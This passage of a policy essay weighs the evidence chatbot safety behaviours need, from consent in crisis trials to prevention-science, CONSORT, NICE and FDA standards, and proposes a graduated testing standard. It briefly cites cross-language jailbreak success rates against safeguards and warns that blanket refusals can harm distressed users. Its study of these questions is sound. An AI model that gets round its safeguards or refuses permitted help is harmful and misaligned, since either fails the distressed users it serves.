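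If Morris is right, the charge of secrecy is unfair. A note on a message is still not informed consent, because it does not explain the risks or offer a choice beforehand. No ethics board had reviewed the test. Koko also learned little from it. The volunteers decided when to use the AI, so the comparison was not randomized, and the published accounts mention ratings and response times but no measure of how recipients fared.

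Asking for consent during a crisis has its own problems. *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate experiment in which Koko randomly gave young social media users either a hotline number or a short safety-planning exercise. Participants had agreed only to Koko's privacy policy and terms of service. Morris defended this by arguing that a consent form at that moment would have driven many people away from the help. He has a point, but agreeing to terms of service is not meaningful consent, because hardly anyone reads them, least of all in a crisis.

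One of two better options is the modified Zelen design used in the outreach trial. Researchers assign people to groups first, then ask for consent only from those offered something new. Simon and colleagues argued that a trial limited to people who had already agreed to outreach would not show how outreach works for everyone else. American rules allow this design only when the research adds no more than minimal risk.

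The other option is to ask users in advance, when they are well, whether they would take part if the chatbot ever flagged them. In the earlier worked example, the detector flagged 26,200 of a million users. At that rate, about 490,000 people would have to agree for the trial to get 12,900 participants. Volunteers may trust the company more than other users do, so the results might not apply to everyone. But the trial needs users' contact details and permission to see their medical records anyway, and they can provide both when they consent. Advance consent is the better choice for a first trial, with occasional reminders to users that they can withdraw.

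Minors are the hardest group to study because ethics boards usually want a parent's permission, and the teenagers with most to hide from their parents may be the ones in most danger. But leaving minors out would mean applying results from adults to them without knowing whether they fit. Trials with teenagers are possible. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts, aged 14 to 18, to one of three single-session interventions, including one delivered by chat. A trial that small can show that teenagers will take part, but detecting a harm of the size discussed here would take thousands of participants.

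## What evidence should be required before and after deployment

Several fields have rules about how much evidence an intervention needs before many people receive it. Few of these rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, but a standard for protective behaviours could borrow much from them.

### Standards in prevention research

*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) sets out the rules of the Society for Prevention Research. Under these rules, a programme is efficacious if it works in ideal conditions and effective if it works in ordinary ones. Developers should offer it widely only once it has met every criterion for effectiveness.

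Under the standards, developers cannot claim efficacy if a trial finds serious harm to an important outcome, or effectiveness if studies reliably find any such harm. Researchers must also report every targeted outcome they measured and follow people up at least once after the programme ends. But measuring harmful side effects is only "desirable", so a programme could pass because nobody had checked whether it hurt people.

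The society's 2005 standards assumed that a proven programme needed no more trials once it had spread. The current ones require further evaluation, because a programme's effect depends on what people would get without it, and that changes over time. For chatbots, that alternative can change with every new model.

These standards are written for programmes that grow from a small trial to wide use, whereas a chatbot safeguard may reach everyone on its first day. Gottfredson and colleagues accept that when the first study covers a whole population, later studies can answer the questions a small trial would have answered. They also warn against making many of the standards mandatory yet, because they deliberately set them above current practice.

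Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, a registry at the University of Colorado Boulder, certifies programmes for young people. Its *Blueprints Standards* require at least one randomized trial or two weaker controlled studies, with at least one measure of behaviour. The Minnesota billboard experiments would not qualify, because they measured only attitudes and similar outcomes. Blueprints rejects any programme with a statistically significant harmful main effect on an outcome the registry covers. According to its *Blueprints Process for Selecting Programs*, staff also search the literature every month, because developers may leave out studies that found no effect.

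A main effect is an average over all participants, so a programme that helps most people but harms a few can still pass. A programme can also pass if its trials were too small to detect the harm. Both sets of standards would still have stopped the two programmes in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, because skills training significantly increased self-harm and care management showed no benefit.

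### Reporting harms

Readers can learn about a trial's harms only if the researchers report them. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist of what a randomized trial report should contain. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023), in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, examined reviews covering 522 trials and found that compliance with earlier advice on reporting harms ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the item. They also cite research showing that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

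Junqueira and colleagues' revised checklist asks researchers to define in advance which harms they will measure and how, to explain how they identified unexpected harms, and to state how many people in each group they analysed for harms. They advise against calling an intervention "safe", because readers may think it does no harm when the researchers mean only that its benefits outweigh its harms. The CONSORT group reissued its main checklist in 2025 (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*).

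### Standards for digital health

The *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), is guidance for health services deciding which digital products to buy. It sorts products into three tiers by intended purpose. Those in the highest tier, which treat, diagnose or guide care, need evidence of effectiveness. Every product needs evidence that it delivers its claimed benefits in practice, and a plan for measuring changes in its performance. According to an earlier NICE user guide, the framework is not meant to assess safety, which it leaves to medical device rules and the health service's own safety standards.

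The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that members wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and to count how often it missed a danger. They wanted its maker to watch for overuse and changes in performance after release, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They wanted much stronger evidence for children.

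The committee paid less attention to whether safeguards work. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists several ways to reduce risk or inform users, including automated reminders of what the device is for, a one-tap button for emergency help and a notice that the AI is not a human therapist. Neither summary includes a request for evidence that these features help or any mention of false positives.

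The table shows how far each standard could apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

| Standard | When it could apply |
|---|---|
| Gottfredson and colleagues | If a company or legislature chose to adopt it |
| Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development | For a fixed message to young people, if the tested version is still in use |
| Junqueira and colleagues | For any randomized trial that a company publishes, but not for unpublished tests |
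| NICE | If a British health service considers buying the chatbot, and even then it is optional |
| FDA committee's advice | Only if the maker markets the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment |

The committee's chair explicitly excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion. US law also exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA updated its policy on such wellness products in January 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the update does not specifically address AI. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after this update. A company can therefore give a crisis message to millions of ChatGPT users without meeting any of these standards.

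### Proposals made for AI

Suhas BN and colleagues argue that no AI system for mental health should be deployed until tests show that it follows the therapy it claims to offer, avoids inventing clinical facts, stays consistent through a long conversation, handles crises safely and works equally well for different groups of people. One proposed test has 360 crisis scenarios.

A strength of this framework is that a system could not pass by adding a hotline number to every reply. Doing so might earn credit for crisis safety but would break the therapy protocol. However, the tests use scripted or recorded conversations, so a system could pass all five without anyone knowing whether patients got better. The first axis also has little to measure when someone talks to ChatGPT about a bad night, because ChatGPT is not following a therapy protocol.

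In March 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, brought together more than 50 people to discuss suicidal crises. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, accept that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may be harmful. Participants wanted shared benchmarks, because companies grade themselves by their own criteria. They also suggested that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. Companies could agree on a benchmark that is wrong about what helps users, so access to conversations would show more about how users fare, especially if the third party could also contact them afterwards.

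The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* collects experts' views on monitoring. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman wants regulators to treat AI like any other health intervention and to check whether it provokes suicide or psychosis. Another contributor, Daniel Barron, thinks the rules should depend on the task, since an assistant that schedules appointments may need no formal regulation.

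Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the chatbot Woebot, describes an elaborate monitoring system in which a safety committee chaired by an outside physician met regularly and staff had 24 hours to report a serious event. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. But at the general US suicide rate, about eight people in a group that size would die by suicide in any two weeks. The company relied on surveys, transcripts and users' own reports, which rarely reveal a death. Its record is therefore weak evidence that nobody came to serious harm, let alone that Woebot's safeguards helped.

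Darcy also warns that if safety procedures are too slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to act as if they were unregulated. That is a good reason to require more evidence only where more is at stake.

### A graduated standard

One reasonable option is a standard with four steps.

| Protective behaviours | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| All | Before release, a written list of ways the behaviour could do harm, and tests with simulated users |
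| Those that reach many distressed users | A staged, randomized release |
| Those with fixed wording, or that a law requires | A study of how users fare |
| All that stay in use | Monitoring, published results and a rule for withdrawal |

Listing the ways a safety behaviour could harm users and running simulated tests take days or weeks and put nobody at risk, so even a small company can do both. The written list determines what a later trial will measure. The simulated tests should look for needless interventions as well as missed crises, and they should cover several languages. Suhas BN and colleagues cite research in which attacks on safeguards succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the attackers mixed languages. For a minor change, such as a new disclaimer on a fictional character's page, the list, the simulated tests and basic monitoring are enough.

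Companies often introduce features gradually. If they choose the first users of a new safeguard at random and ask everyone how they are a week later, the release becomes a randomized trial. Users still waiting would keep the existing safeguard.

A sensible threshold might be 10,000 distressed users a month. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs answers from about 4,600 people to detect a fall in contact with care from 40% to 36%. If two in five reply, a company at the threshold would need to contact 11,500 people, which would take just over a month. Companies below the threshold could run a trial together.

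If a scripted response is wrong, it repeats the mistake with everyone who triggers it. A legal requirement makes this worse, because a company that notices the harm may not be allowed to stop. There is also no comparison group once every user gets the required message. Legislatures should allow approved trials to test alternatives to the required message, help fund those trials, and have the requirement expire on a set date unless they review the evidence and renew it.

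After deployment, companies should keep contacting a random sample of users, through an independent organisation if possible, and publish the results whatever they are. Before the first results arrive, they should write down what would make them withdraw the behaviour, such as users faring significantly worse than under the alternative, or a dangerous fault found in transcripts. If they withdraw it, they should return to the best-tested safeguard available. Removing a safeguard altogether should require as much evidence as introducing one.

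People who think safeguards almost never do harm could reasonably set the threshold for a randomized release much higher. Others might prefer the rule for new drugs, which allows no general use before successful trials, but that would leave users without new safeguards for years. Requiring only monitoring would seldom show whether a safeguard caused any harm.

### Applying it to a non-human reminder

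New York already requires reminders at least every three hours, so this standard would call for a study of their outcomes. The list of possible harms would include deeper loneliness and more intense confiding. Simulated tests could check whether a reminder ever interrupts someone who is disclosing a suicide plan.

California does not require recurring reminders for adults, so a companion app could run the trial there. The app would randomly assign users when a conversation first reached three hours, because both groups would have had the same experience until then. Half would get recurring reminders from then on, and the other half would see only the notice at the start. The trial would need about 3,140 people to answer the follow-up to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations.

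The trial should also record whether people still notice the tenth reminder. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems. If they are right, the reminders may do little good or harm.

If the reminders made people lonelier without benefit, New York could keep the opening notice and drop the repeated ones. If they made no difference, legislators might still keep them for the sake of honesty, since an ignored reminder burdens users very little. In the meantime, companies in New York could compare wordings, since the law doesn't prescribe one.

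### Applying it to a crisis referral

Crisis referrals should stay in place while researchers study which form works best. Many states require them, some users might die without one, and no trial has shown that they do more harm than good.

A company that wanted its AI to continue the conversation instead of only giving a hotline number would first list the ways each response could do harm. For example, users given only a number might feel rejected, and users who keep talking to the AI might become dependent on it. The company would then run simulated tests, followed by the staged trial described earlier.

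If either version led to significantly more self-harm, the company would switch everyone to the other. If the trial found no difference and was large enough to rule out a serious difference, the company could choose between them based on users' distress or even their preferences. It would keep giving the number in either case.

A later trial could test a warm handoff, in which the person helping a patient introduces them directly to the person who will help them next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs work better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot might do something similar by opening a chat with a crisis counsellor, if enough counsellors were available.

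### Delay can cost lives

Suppose a new crisis message would prevent ten deaths a week if everyone got it. Giving it to only half of users for the first eight weeks would leave 40 people to die who could have been saved. Now suppose the message would instead cause ten deaths a week if everyone got it. Releasing it to everyone would cause 1,040 deaths over two years, whereas the same staged release would limit the deaths to 40 if it detected the harm after eight weeks.

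If these are the only two possibilities, the staged release saves lives on average when the chance of harm is above about 4%. If it would detect the harm only half the time, the chance has to be above 7%. False alarms, which could make the company drop a good message, would raise both figures. Only about 3.4% of the estimates in the crime-prevention reviews showed significant harm, so waiting could easily lead to more deaths than it prevents.

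The standard therefore needs an exception for emergencies. When a safeguard fixes an obviously dangerous problem, such as a chatbot describing suicide methods, the company should release the safeguard to everyone immediately and study it afterwards. The objection to testing first is much weaker when the company wants to replace an existing safeguard. In a trial of two crisis messages, for example, everyone gets a hotline number from the first day.

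### Models change faster than trials finish

At the FDA meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that systems that change constantly are nearly impossible to evaluate. The model that produced the replies may well be out of use before an 18-month follow-up ends.

Model changes are a smaller problem for studies of scripted responses, because a banner or reminder can stay the same when the model changes. When a model writes the replies, it has to stay the same only while participants are using it, which may be a few weeks. Researchers can continue to follow up with participants after the company retires the model. The results would still help the company decide whether its next model should keep talking to users after a referral.

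The company could repeat the simulated tests on each new model to check that the model still follows the rules from the trial. If it doesn't, the trial's result no longer applies. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, proposed a similar division of work for medical devices, in which developers test continuously and the FDA audits how they do it. The FDA already has a framework for approving planned software updates in advance.

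But simulated tests cannot reveal every change that matters to users. A warmer model might make the same referral feel more like a rejection. Companies could look for such effects by permanently assigning a small share of users at random to one of two acceptable versions. Each model might provide too little data to support a conclusion, but researchers could pool the results, as they did with the Scared Straight studies.

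### Companies could use doubt as an excuse

A company could cite the lack of trials to justify removing safeguards. It might want to do so for commercial reasons, since refusals and interruptions drive some users away. Requiring evidence for removal would help if the company had to pass a non-inferiority test with a strict margin.

Legal protection could also give companies a reason to find out whether their safety behaviours help or harm users. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest protecting developers who follow agreed guidelines on crisis support, and they want independent audits. Governments could offer this protection only to companies that register their trials in advance, let outsiders analyse the data and publish the results. Otherwise a company could follow the guidelines for years without learning whether they help users.

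Unless the standard were part of a law or an enforceable agreement, it would not stop a company from abandoning voluntary safeguards.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Critics could object that it would be perverse to require a trial of a hotline banner but not of the model. They could argue that chatbots create the danger, and that companies have released them to more than a billion people without showing that they are good for anyone in distress. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a review in which only 16% of studies of chatbots based on large language models tested clinical efficacy.

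A company that markets a chatbot as therapy should have to show that it works, and this is feasible. In a randomized trial with 210 people, those who used Therabot saw their symptoms of depression and anxiety improve more than the comparison group did. General-purpose chatbots are harder to test because people use the same model for help with tax returns and panic attacks. As Barron argues, nobody can judge whether a system is safe without specifying the task, so the requirement would have to apply to particular uses, such as talking to someone who is suicidal.

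However, putting the burden of proof on the model does not settle which safeguards to use. A curt referral that discourages someone from seeking help does the same harm even if the model was also never tested in a trial. If regulators kept chatbots out of emotional conversations until their makers had proved them safe, every distressed user would get a refusal, which is itself a protective behaviour that could do harm.

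The burden of proof could depend on the decision. In an emergency, whoever wants less protection should have to justify it, because a missing safeguard can be fatal. A legislature that wants to require one message for everyone for years should have to show that the message helps, or at least commit to finding out. A company can introduce a reasonable safeguard without proof that it works, but the more people it reaches and the longer it stays in place, the less excuse the company has for not knowing how it affects them.
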